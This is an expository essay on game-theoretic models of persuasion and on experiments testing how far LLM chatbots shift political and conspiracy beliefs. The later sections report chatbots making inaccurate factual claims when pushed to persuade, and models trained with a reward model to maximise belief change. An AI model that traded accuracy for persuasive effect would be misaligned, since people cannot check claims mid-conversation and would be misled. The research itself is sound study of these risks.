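A wish can act like an extra signal, as in Mayraz's model. Suppose the judge would like the defendant to be guilty, and this multiplies her odds of guilt by 1.5. She then convicts once the evidence alone justifies a probability of guilt of 0.4 (odds of 2 to 3), so the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. If she would like the defendant to be innocent and the wish divides her odds by 1.5, the evidence must justify a probability of 0.6, and the highest rate falls to 50 per cent.

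| Judge's wish | Evidence needed to convict | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.4 | 75% | 55% |
| None | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Innocent | 0.6 | 50% | 80% |

The judge who wants a conviction would have done better without any investigation, since she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70 per cent of the time. The reluctant judge does better than the neutral one, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. So resistance to a persuader's conclusion can protect a receiver even when it comes from a bias.

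The prosecutor doesn't need to know why the judge leans his way, because a judge with no wish whose earlier reading had put her at 0.39 would respond to his investigation just as the first judge in the table does. But he does need to know whether her stated belief already includes the wish. If she says 0.3 with the wish included, he should design the investigation for an ordinary judge at 0.3. The evidence alone then justifies only 0.22, and he will win 56 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the 0.3 did not include the wish.

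### When persuader and receiver disagree

If the judge's lean gives her a prior probability of guilt of 0.39 while the prosecutor's is 0.3, she expects the report to be "guilty" 78 per cent of the time and he expects 75 per cent. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a persuader can make use of such disagreements, in a model where the two parties know that their priors differ and agree about how any test works.

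In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a value of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. She therefore expects a pilot study that revealed the true value to lower his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average.

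She can still gain from a pilot that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the value must be 1 or 2, and he thinks 2 is five times as likely, so his effort rises to 1.83. She gives this second result a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives it only 0.6, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as before. Both are content with the pilot because each thinks the other has misjudged the likely result.

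Alonso and Câmara prove that a persuader can gain in this way for almost any pair of priors when the receiver acts on an expected value and there are at least three possible values. The persuader expects this gain based on her own prior. If the bureaucrat's prior is accurate, his average effort stays at 1.7 and the politician gains nothing. She also needs to know his whole prior, since a pilot designed for someone else who expects 1.7 might fail on him. The bureaucrat can protect himself by insisting on a pilot that distinguishes the worst value from the best, which this one lumps together.

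### Wishes that depend on the stakes

The judge's wish was fixed, but a person's wishes often depend on what they stand to gain. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022), the receiver enjoys expecting a good outcome but suffers psychologically for straying from the Bayesian belief. As in Bronnikov's model, the wish multiplies each outcome's Bayesian probability by a factor. Here the factor is e^(ρu), where u is the payoff in that outcome from the action the receiver intends to take, and ρ is how wishful the receiver is.

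Suppose a preventive treatment gives a payoff of 1 whether or not an illness strikes, while going without it gives 2 if a person stays well and 0 if they fall ill. A Bayesian takes the treatment once the risk r reaches 50 per cent. For a wishful person with ρ = 1, the treatment is worth 1 and going without it is worth ln[(1 − r)e² + r], so they accept the treatment only when the evidence implies a risk of at least e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent. If people start at a risk of 30 per cent, a health agency that designs its information as the prosecutor did could persuade Bayesians 60 per cent of the time but wishful people only 41 per cent.

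By contrast, a broker selling a risky product benefits from a client's wishful thinking. Suppose the product pays 2 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, while a deposit pays a safe 1. A Bayesian client buys when the chance of a rise reaches 50 per cent, and a wishful client when it reaches 27 per cent. If both start at 20 per cent, the broker can persuade the Bayesian to buy with a probability of at most 40 per cent, and the wishful client with a probability of at most 74 per cent. Augias and Barreto conclude that wishful receivers are easier to push towards risky choices with high payoffs than towards caution. They suggest this may be why information campaigns often fail to increase preventive health care. Their paper doesn't test this explanation, and people may also refuse a treatment because of its price or because they distrust whoever offers it.

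The persuader in this model must know the receiver's stakes and how prone the receiver is to wishful thinking. The receiver's main defence is conclusive evidence, because wishful thinking can't raise a probability of zero. But a persuader such as a broker has no reason to supply such evidence, so it has to come from someone else.

A persuader who addresses a whole electorate can also polarise it without meaning to. In another of Augias and Barreto's applications, a politician releases information to win a majority for a proposal, and her best strategy is to persuade the median voter. Voters who end up in favour and those who end up against distort their beliefs in opposite directions. If partisan preferences are spread evenly around the median, this strategy also divides beliefs as much as possible.

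### Do people tailor their messages?

The persuaders in these models know what receivers want and act on it. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether ordinary people do the same. He recruited American social media users and assigned them to be senders or receivers. The questions were factual, and he expected Democrats and Republicans to prefer different answers to them. One asked whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Receivers said how likely each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer and chose whether to send a true or a false message. They made a separate choice for each prior a receiver might hold, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and sometimes they also knew the receiver's party. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true.

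Thaler paid some senders according to how truthful receivers rated them, and paid others regardless of the ratings. Senders paid for ratings sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often, an increase of about a third. When receivers had the same prior, these senders were 7.1 points more likely to send a false message if the receiver's party favoured the false answer than if it favoured the true one, though that estimate is not very precise (standard error 3.2 points). Senders whose pay didn't depend on ratings ignored the receiver's party, which suggests that those paid for ratings were not just being kind or expressing their own politics.

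Senders could choose differently for each prior, so the party effect can't come from senders matching what receivers already believed. It could still have come from senders thinking that a receiver expects people to slant messages against the receiver's party. Even a Bayesian receiver with that expectation would have reason to trust a message that favoured their party.

A second experiment removed this possibility by making a computer the source. Receivers judged its messages as in Thaler's earlier study of True News and Fake News, and senders only picked whether the "above" or the "below" message would be rated. Paid senders were 14.5 points more likely to pick the false message when it suited the receiver's party, with a standard error of 4.5. Most senders were willing to pay to learn a receiver's party on political questions, but not on neutral ones, and they used what they learned to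 choose more false messages. Senders correctly expected receivers to trust congenial news more, but overestimated how much more.

Receivers did not expect this. Thaler told them truthfully how their sender was paid, yet they rated paid and unpaid senders as almost equally truthful. Payment also made no significant difference to their predictions of what senders would do.

Thaler's explanation is that people think they are less biased than others think they are. A receiver who believes he judges welcome and unwelcome news alike sees no reason for anyone to flatter him. In Thaler's model, a sender who expects an unwelcome truth to lower her rating by ten points will tell it only if honesty is worth at least ten points to her. Receivers who underestimate that penalty will expect more honesty than they get.

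A receiver who expects tailoring should trust pleasant news a little less than unpleasant news, but Thaler's receivers tended to trust it more. Suppose, roughly in line with the first experiment, that senders lie 25 per cent of the time when the truth is welcome and 32 per cent when it isn't. For a receiver who starts at 50 per cent, a welcome message is true with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.32), or 70 per cent, and an unwelcome one with probability 0.68/(0.68 + 0.25), or 73 per cent.

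Telling these receivers about the senders' incentives did not protect them, perhaps because they mistook an incentive to seem truthful for an incentive to be truthful. Paying senders for accuracy instead of ratings would remove their reason to flatter, at least in the model. Learning afterwards whether a message was true should also help, as it did in *Facts Over Partisanship*, but Thaler's receivers had to rate each message without that feedback.

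### Interpreting facts that everyone knows

A persuader with no new facts can offer a new interpretation of old ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, an investor thought any success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the same rate governs all five ventures, Bayes' rule gives the sixth a 4/7 chance of success, or 57 per cent. If she accepts the entrepreneur's claim that he changed after the second failure, so that only the last three ventures count, her estimate rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent.

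In this model, the receiver accepts whichever explanation makes the known facts more probable. If the success rate is constant, this exact record has a probability of 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. Under the entrepreneur's story, the probability is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 per cent, because two failures in a row and three successes in a row are each fairly likely when the rate can differ between the two runs. The investor therefore prefers the story, even though the success rate is constant in this example.

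The better an explanation fits the facts, the less it can change anyone's mind, because expected facts are uninformative. By Bayes' rule, an explanation can raise the probability of a claim from p to t only if it gives the facts an overall probability of at most p/t. For the judge who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5, that limit is 0.6. This equals the prosecutor's ceiling, but here it applies to the facts of one case. If the judge's own explanation gives the known facts a probability below 0.6, and she will consider any alternative the prosecutor suggests, he can find one that fits at least as well and makes her convict. The 0.6 limit is a weak restriction, because a detailed record is improbable under almost any explanation.

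A receiver's prior protects them from extravagant claims about ordinary events. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James. Such players are so rare that the shot would be convincing evidence only if almost nobody else could make it, and the fan knows that many players can.

More data may not help the investor. A longer record gives the entrepreneur more points at which he can say that things changed, and a highly random process nearly always produces patterns that a false story fits better than the truth does. A prior over explanations would help, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume receivers lack one. Suppose the investor had thought, before the entrepreneur spoke, that there was a 5 per cent chance of a change after the second venture. His story fits the record five times as well as no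 change does, so its probability rises to 21 per cent, and her estimate of the next venture's chance of success rises from 57 to 62 per cent instead of 80. It would also help her to remember that he chose the story after seeing the record.

Competition between persuaders helps less here than in the trial, where letting the defence order its own tests made every verdict correct. Each persuader needs an explanation that fits the facts better than the rival's, and the explanations that fit best make the facts look unsurprising given what receivers already believed. Receivers then learn little from facts that should have changed their minds. An adviser who wants them to reach the right conclusion may even have to offer a false explanation that leads there, because the true one would lose to a rival's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest this may be why beliefs often seem stubborn even though a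 single persuader can move them a good deal, as Coppock's op-ed experiments also found.

To use this method, a persuader must know how receivers explain the facts on their own and which alternatives they would entertain. Receivers with different priors find different stories convincing, so a persuader does better with private messages tailored to each. If he must say the same thing to everyone, he may be unable to persuade both of two people he could have persuaded separately. Public messages therefore protect receivers more when the receivers differ more.

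### Under-reaction and repetition

Under-reaction makes a single report less effective. In an example from *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026), a judge has a prior of 0.25 and moves only halfway from it to the Bayesian answer. To get her to 0.5, a report must be strong enough to move a Bayesian judge to 0.75. The prosecutor's best single investigation therefore wins a third of the time, compared with half the time with a Bayesian judge.

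The judge's caution also gives the prosecutor another chance when the report proves innocence. A Bayesian judge's belief in guilt would fall to 0, and no later evidence could raise it, but this judge's belief falls only to 0.125. The prosecutor can then order another test, which he must also report honestly. If the test always detects guilt and gives a false alarm for one innocent defendant in 49, an alarm should raise a belief of 0.125 to 0.875. She moves half that distance, to 0.5, and convicts. This raises his chance of winning from 33.3 to 34.7 per cent, and further tests add a little more. For a Bayesian judge, the order and number of reports would make no difference.

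Azrieli and Das show a limit to what repetition can achieve. If the defendant is innocent, honest reports can't raise the judge's expected belief in guilt above 0.25, so her belief can reach 0.5 at most half the time. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the conviction rate can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent. Azrieli and Das don't show that a prosecutor could reach this limit.

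Splitting information can also hurt the persuader. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) examines a judge who starts with a 0.3 belief in guilt and moves only halfway to the Bayesian posterior. A prosecutor who gives her two reports, the first a diluted version of his best single investigation, does worse than with one report because she under-reacts each time. Two reports help him if the judge over-reacts. Azrieli and Das's prosecutor gains because he begins with his best single investigation and continues only if it fails.

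The form of under-reaction also matters. Kobayashi proves that timing makes no difference if the receiver shrinks each message's likelihood ratio by raising it to the same power below 1, because the shrunken ratios have the same product however many messages carry the evidence. Hill's participants, who treated a ratio of 3 as about 2.2, come close to this pattern. A judge who under-reacted as they did would convict 52 per cent of the time rather than 60 per cent, and the prosecutor could not make up the difference by sending several messages instead of one.

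A judge who moves only a fixed fraction of the way to the Bayesian answer can protect herself by working out that answer from all the evidence together at the end, then moving that fraction once from her original belief. The sequence of reports again makes no difference, because the prosecutor's extra chance depends on her starting each update from her belief after the previous report.

### Learning the receiver's bias

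To plan any of this, a persuader needs to know how strongly the receiver under-reacts to evidence, and may be able to infer it from her choices. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bet. A bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Somebody draws one at random, flips it and gets heads, so the chance that it is the fair coin falls from 50 to 36 per cent. The receiver may now pay $1 to flip it again and win $1.40 if it lands heads. A Bayesian would expect to win $1.06 on average. If the receiver is indifferent to risk and declines, she must still think the fair coin at least 46 per cent likely, so she has moved no more than a quarter of the way to the Bayesian answer. Further bets could narrow the estimate of how responsive she is.

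The inference relies on knowing her payoffs. Even without any bias towards her prior, she would decline the bet if she dislikes risk or suspects that the person offering it has switched coins. Chen and colleagues' method and the work that builds on it assume that neither is the case.

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider a persuader who must learn in this way while also trying to persuade. An online marketplace, for example, warns a merchant about possible fraud and wants her to verify the order, but sees only whether she does. In one numerical case, the receiver starts with a belief of 0.25, acts once it reaches 0.60, and moves 70 per cent of the way to the Bayesian answer. A warning must then be strong enough to bring a Bayesian to 0.75, and the best policy gets the receiver to act a third of the time.

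If the marketplace estimates that she moves only 60 per cent of the way, it will issue stronger and rarer warnings, and she will act 30 per cent of the time, 3 percentage points less than with a correct estimate. If it estimates 80 per cent, its warnings will justify a probability of only 0.69 and she will never act, a loss of all 33 points. A persuader who tests the midpoint of the possible range each time overestimates her responsiveness too often. Pan and colleagues' method approaches the receiver's true responsiveness from below in small steps, and takes much smaller steps after each failure.

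The persuader's total loss from not knowing the receiver's bias then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can do better. This double logarithm is about 2.6 after a million rounds and 3.0 after a billion, so in the model, a receiver who meets the persuader often gets almost no protection from having an unknown bias. An unknown prior may protect her more, because the loss from having to learn it grows, in general, with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

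These results come from theorems and simulations, not human participants. They assume that the receiver's bias is fixed, that the persuader already knows what the receiver wants, and that the receiver never acts by mistake. Pan and colleagues leave noisy behaviour as an open question, which seems important because Hill's participants often did not change their beliefs.

They also show that a receiver of this kind is never worse off than if nobody had tried to persuade her. She responds too little to evidence, so a warning strong enough to move her is more than strong enough to justify the action. The judge who wanted a conviction had no such safeguard. The model does not allow the merchant to think ahead. Each refusal leads the marketplace to send her more reliable warnings, so a merchant who understood this would have a reason to refuse more often at the beginning.

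## Conversational AI as the persuader

The prosecutor and the online marketplace had to assume a receiver's prior or infer it from her behavior, but a chatbot can ask her about it. An advertiser with one video can't tell that Carl barely changes his mind because he is already sure, while Dan barely changes his because he distrusts the outlet. In a few turns, a chatbot could find out what each man believes, how sure he is and why. It could then give Dan the same facts from a source he trusts, and look for evidence Carl hasn't already taken into account.

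Since 2024, researchers have used chatbots to test whether this helps. The chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject.

### What knowing the receiver adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen in advance. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and after a conversation their ratings were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's stance than a control group's. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

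Some models received the person's initial rating and written reasons. The researchers trained others on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, party and similar details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

Other experiments have also found no clear benefit from personalisation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in Poland's 2025 presidential election. A non-personalised version was slightly less persuasive than the standard one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

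The comparison probably understates what a chatbot gains by listening, because even a model with no background information reads what the person types. Giving many arguments may also substitute for knowing about the person. Suppose a voter opposes a policy for one of five equally common reasons. An advertisement that answers one of them will address her objection one time in five. A chatbot will address it every time if it either asks for her reason first or works through all five.

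That substitute fails when there are too many possible reasons to list. This happens with conspiracy theories, since each believer may cite different evidence for a different plot.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked what makes chatbots effective against conspiracy beliefs. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model restated the belief in one sentence, and the person rated its truth from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave at least 50. They then talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and rated the sentence again.

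The first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared a baseline conversation with seven variations.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the chatbot will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
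| First rating taken before the person gives evidence | 10.3 |
| Chatbot told to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, without facts, differed credibly from the baseline. In that version, the chatbot used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so tone, length or apparent neutrality may have had smaller effects.

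The ban on facts also removed several things at once, including sources, precision and direct rebuttal. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also caution that such bans may make a model worse at conversation generally. That could explain part of the drop, but hardly two-thirds of the effect.

In the second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. A single message written for the person's stated belief lowered it by 11.8 points. So once the chatbot has the person's reasons, it can achieve most of the effect with one message. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversation, which moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model.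 The gap may have been larger because their messages made a general case for a policy instead of addressing an individual's belief.

### Which believers moved

Costello and colleagues also examined whose views changed most. They did not plan these analyses in advance, and most use the second experiment to compare the full conversation with the unrelated one. The results for trust in AI combine data from that experiment and two earlier ones, and those for actively open-minded thinking come from one of the earlier two. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of people's scores from the average.

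| Characteristic | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.1 points larger per point on a 7-point scale |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 3.7 points larger per SD |
| Initial belief in the theory | 0.9 points smaller per SD, not significant |
| Importance of the theory to the person | 2.4 points smaller per SD, not significant |
| Friends and family who agree | 1.8 points smaller per SD, not significant |
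| Having heard counterarguments before | 0.7 points smaller per SD, not significant |
| Finding those counterarguments weak | 3.5 points smaller per SD |

People with more trust moved more, as a smaller σ² predicts, but those one standard deviation below the average in trust still moved 10.7 points. So the chatbot's effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine.

The result for importance is less certain. People who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world moved 9.8 points, and everyone else moved 14.7. A difference of a third would matter to a persuader, but with groups of this size it could be chance. Even a real difference would not show that the first group had firmer priors, because people can care about a belief without being sure of it.

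Prior exposure to counterarguments is more directly relevant to the models. A person who has already taken an argument into account should not change her view when she hears it again, yet people who had heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as people who had heard few. Perhaps the chatbot's arguments were new to both groups. People who remembered the earlier arguments as weak did change their views less, which could mean that they discount good arguments or that they had found good answers to them. Measuring whether people already knew the chatbot's particular arguments would help distinguish between these explanations.

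The result for actively open-minded thinking fits the definition of the trait, since people who match their opinions to the evidence should respond to a well-supported case. But participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have rated themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds. The statistical evidence is also mixed. The link passes the usual significance test, but the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio comparing the statistical models with and without the link, is only 1.09 in its favour, so the data are almost as probable without the link as with it.

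Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, seem to contradict the finding about initial belief. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading a short AI response. People with stronger initial beliefs moved less towards the AI's position and changed sides less often. Strength here means extremity, measured as distance from the midpoint, so some of the result is arithmetic. Someone at 95 per cent can move only 5 points towards a response that agrees with them, and must move more than 45 points to change sides. Costello and colleagues' chatbot always argued against the belief, so people at the top of the scale had room to move towards its position.

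Wu and colleagues also found that some apparent backfire came from participants misreading which side the AI had taken. People moved away from the AI's actual position in 19 per cent of trials, but away from the position they thought it had taken in 12 per cent.

### Strong evidence or weak priors?

Costello and colleagues conclude that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence far more than theories of motivated reasoning suggest, and that relevant counterevidence seldom reaches them. The models allow a rough estimate of the evidence's effect. In the first experiment, the baseline conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. Read as probabilities, these are odds of 4.1 to 1 and 2.3 to 1, so the conversation had the effect of a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 against the theory. Hill's participants updated on a single computer signal that was right three times in four as if its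 likelihood ratio were about 2.2. The chatbot's 26 or so factual claims together therefore had slightly less effect than one such signal.

The typical believer still thought the theory probably true, although some people moved much further. Among those who began above 50, 16.5 per cent ended below it in the first experiment and 23 per cent in the second. This is a large shift for a short conversation on a subject where people supposedly don't change their minds, but it could equally have come from a firm prior and a strong message or from a loose prior and a message that people heavily discounted.

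The similar shifts at every level of initial belief suggest that many people held those beliefs less firmly than their ratings implied. If everyone falls by 13 points, going from 65 to 52 requires a likelihood ratio of 1.7 against the theory, while going from 95 to 82 requires one of 4.2. The most confident believers probably did not receive, or accept, evidence more than twice as strong. A rating of 95 on a slider more likely expresses enthusiasm for the theory than a considered view that it is nineteen times as likely to be true as false.

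A direct test would measure people's uncertainty before the conversation by asking for a range as well as a best guess, as Stoetzer and colleagues did with election polls. None of the chatbot experiments described here did so.

### Voters who already know the candidates

Elections offer an indirect test, because voters know some choices much better than others. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one candidate or the other. The table shows how far apart the two groups ended on a 100-point preference scale. The last row is for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which the chatbot argued for or against.

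| Choice | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, United States, 2024 | 2.9 points |
| Carney or Poilievre, Canada, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, Poland, 2025 | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 22.7 |

The gap was smallest for the American presidential candidates and largest for an obscure ballot measure, as we would expect if people are hardest to persuade about what they already know best. Broockman and Kalla's comparison of Biden and Trump fits the same explanation. But familiarity may not explain the whole pattern in the gap, because the countries, models and instructions also differed. If people are much more attached to their party's candidate than to a drug policy, that would also shrink the gap for the candidates.

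Facts mattered in these experiments too. Telling chatbots to avoid them reduced the gap from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

In the American experiment, chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Supporters had less room to move on the scale, and their views were already closer to the chatbot's message. They could still become more likely to vote. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the corresponding difference among Harris supporters was 2.1 points.

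More than half of each candidate's supporters were already certain to vote, so a ceiling hid most of the turnout effect. Among Trump supporters who began below 100 per cent, the gain was 4.0 points, against 0.8 among those who began at 100. Among Harris supporters, the gains were 5.2 and 0.5 points. The evidence for a turnout effect is weaker elsewhere. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters gained significantly, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

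Such changes are easy to misread, as the Canadian data also show. Carney supporters who began below 100 per cent rose by 5.4 points after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who began at 100 fell by 1.2. Random variation in people's answers would produce the same pattern, and the gain relative to the rival chatbot was only 0.5 points.

Lin and colleagues then used causal forests to look for the kinds of people who moved most. This method repeatedly splits a sample by characteristics such as age or ideology to find groups in which the effect differs. In Canada the most important characteristic was trust in AI, with larger effects among people who trusted it more. In Poland it was age, with smaller effects among older people. The search was exploratory, and it included political interest, warmth towards each side and initial preference, but not how certain people were of that preference.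 It therefore could not test the variable that matters most in the Bayesian model.

The ballot measure shows that an extreme view may be weakly held. Strong opponents of legal psychedelics became 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, while strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable. People without extreme views moved roughly 11 points in each direction, ending 22.7 points apart. The strong opponents therefore moved at least as far as people without extreme views, though the study included only 99 strong opponents.

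Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

### A chatbot with a party label

Warning people that a chatbot wants to persuade them made it only slightly less persuasive in Costello and colleagues' experiment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a larger drop when people were warned that the chatbot favours the other party. The study included 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds.

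Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added political details about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who saw the strongest one. The share who completely abandoned the view was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent with the strongest one. A neutral warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference.

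A Bayesian who trusts a source less should change their mind less. If listeners had weighted the chatbot's case and their prior equally (K = 0.5), a 28 per cent smaller shift would mean that K fell to 0.36. Raising the noise variance σ² by nearly 80 per cent would have the same effect.

But the warning reduced persuasion even among people whose mistaken view was more typical of the other party, which fits poorly with careful reasoning about slant. A Republican who favours rent control and believes that ChatGPT leans left, for example, should find it especially credible when it argues against rent control, because that argument runs against its slant. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of directional motivated reasoning. But people could equally respond this way to any source they consider generally unreliable.

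The warning worked about as well on strong partisans as on weak ones, and on people who said they knew the topic well as on those who did not. In this experiment, as in Little and Nunnari's, the situation seems to matter more than the type of person.

People can be persuaded by a chatbot even while arguing against it. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot that took the opposite side. People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who argued against it, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Little and Nunnari had suggested reducing polarisation by having people argue against their own views. In this study, hearing a well-informed opponent make the other side's case apparently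 changed people's views more than making that case themselves.

### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, did worse than those told simply to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

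The extra claims were less reliable. The researchers rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78 per cent under other instructions but 62 per cent when the model was told to supply facts. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate but did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

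Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 19,145 Americans and found no overall benefit from the same instruction. In their second experiment, chatbots argued against each person's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows, for this experiment, how many percentage points the share of people supporting the policy moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

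| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the drop for GPT-5 resembles a clearer one for GPT-4.1 in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. The findings are compatible if models use facts by default, because banning facts then removes their main means of persuasion, while asking for more adds little. The normal model also predicts diminishing returns, as when Una's first report moved her further than the next fifteen together.

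Chen and colleagues had a model rate the conversations to find what else might make them persuasive. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Those in which the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition, were more persuasive, and those in which it rebutted people directly were less so. These are correlations, and a chatbot may urge action because the person already seems convinced.

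Their first experiment also compared chatbots with a campaign video. On tuition, chatbots raised support by 20 points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. This fairly compares what a campaign could offer people, but the amounts of argument weren't equal, since a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for persuasion. They trained a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's view, on 56,283 conversations with real people. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

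This raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points. The effect of one small model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training models to copy the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more or less persuasive, although it made their claims more accurate.

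Rehearsal lowered the accuracy of the open models' claims by 2.2 percentage points. The developer's own training had a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasiveness, so a developer's training choices could matter more than model size.

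They then estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation would move the average person 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate in these conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average. Opponents move furthest partly because they start furthest from the message, as in the normal model. A Bayesian who knew how many of the claims were false would discount them all, but people who cannot check claims during a conversation may give a false one the same weight as a true one.

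Collecting tens of thousands of human conversations is expensive, so a developer might prefer to practice on language models that play the receivers. Success would depend on whether the models react as people do. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested this by giving ten models the materials from four political experiments that had induced accuracy or directional motives in people. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position on an energy law.

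The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Across the experimental conditions, the correlation between a model's average answers and people's ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and most were weak. In the energy experiment, models reproduced whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change support in 36 to 71 per cent of cases, and in another experiment in 17 to 54 per cent. The researchers excluded some models because they declined to answer too often. The models' judgements of argument strength also differed from people's.

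Most of the tests gave the models no party or personality, so the models had no partisan loyalty to imitate. A smaller test that added demographic details to one experiment supported the same conclusion. The models were also small or are now old, and current ones may imitate people better.

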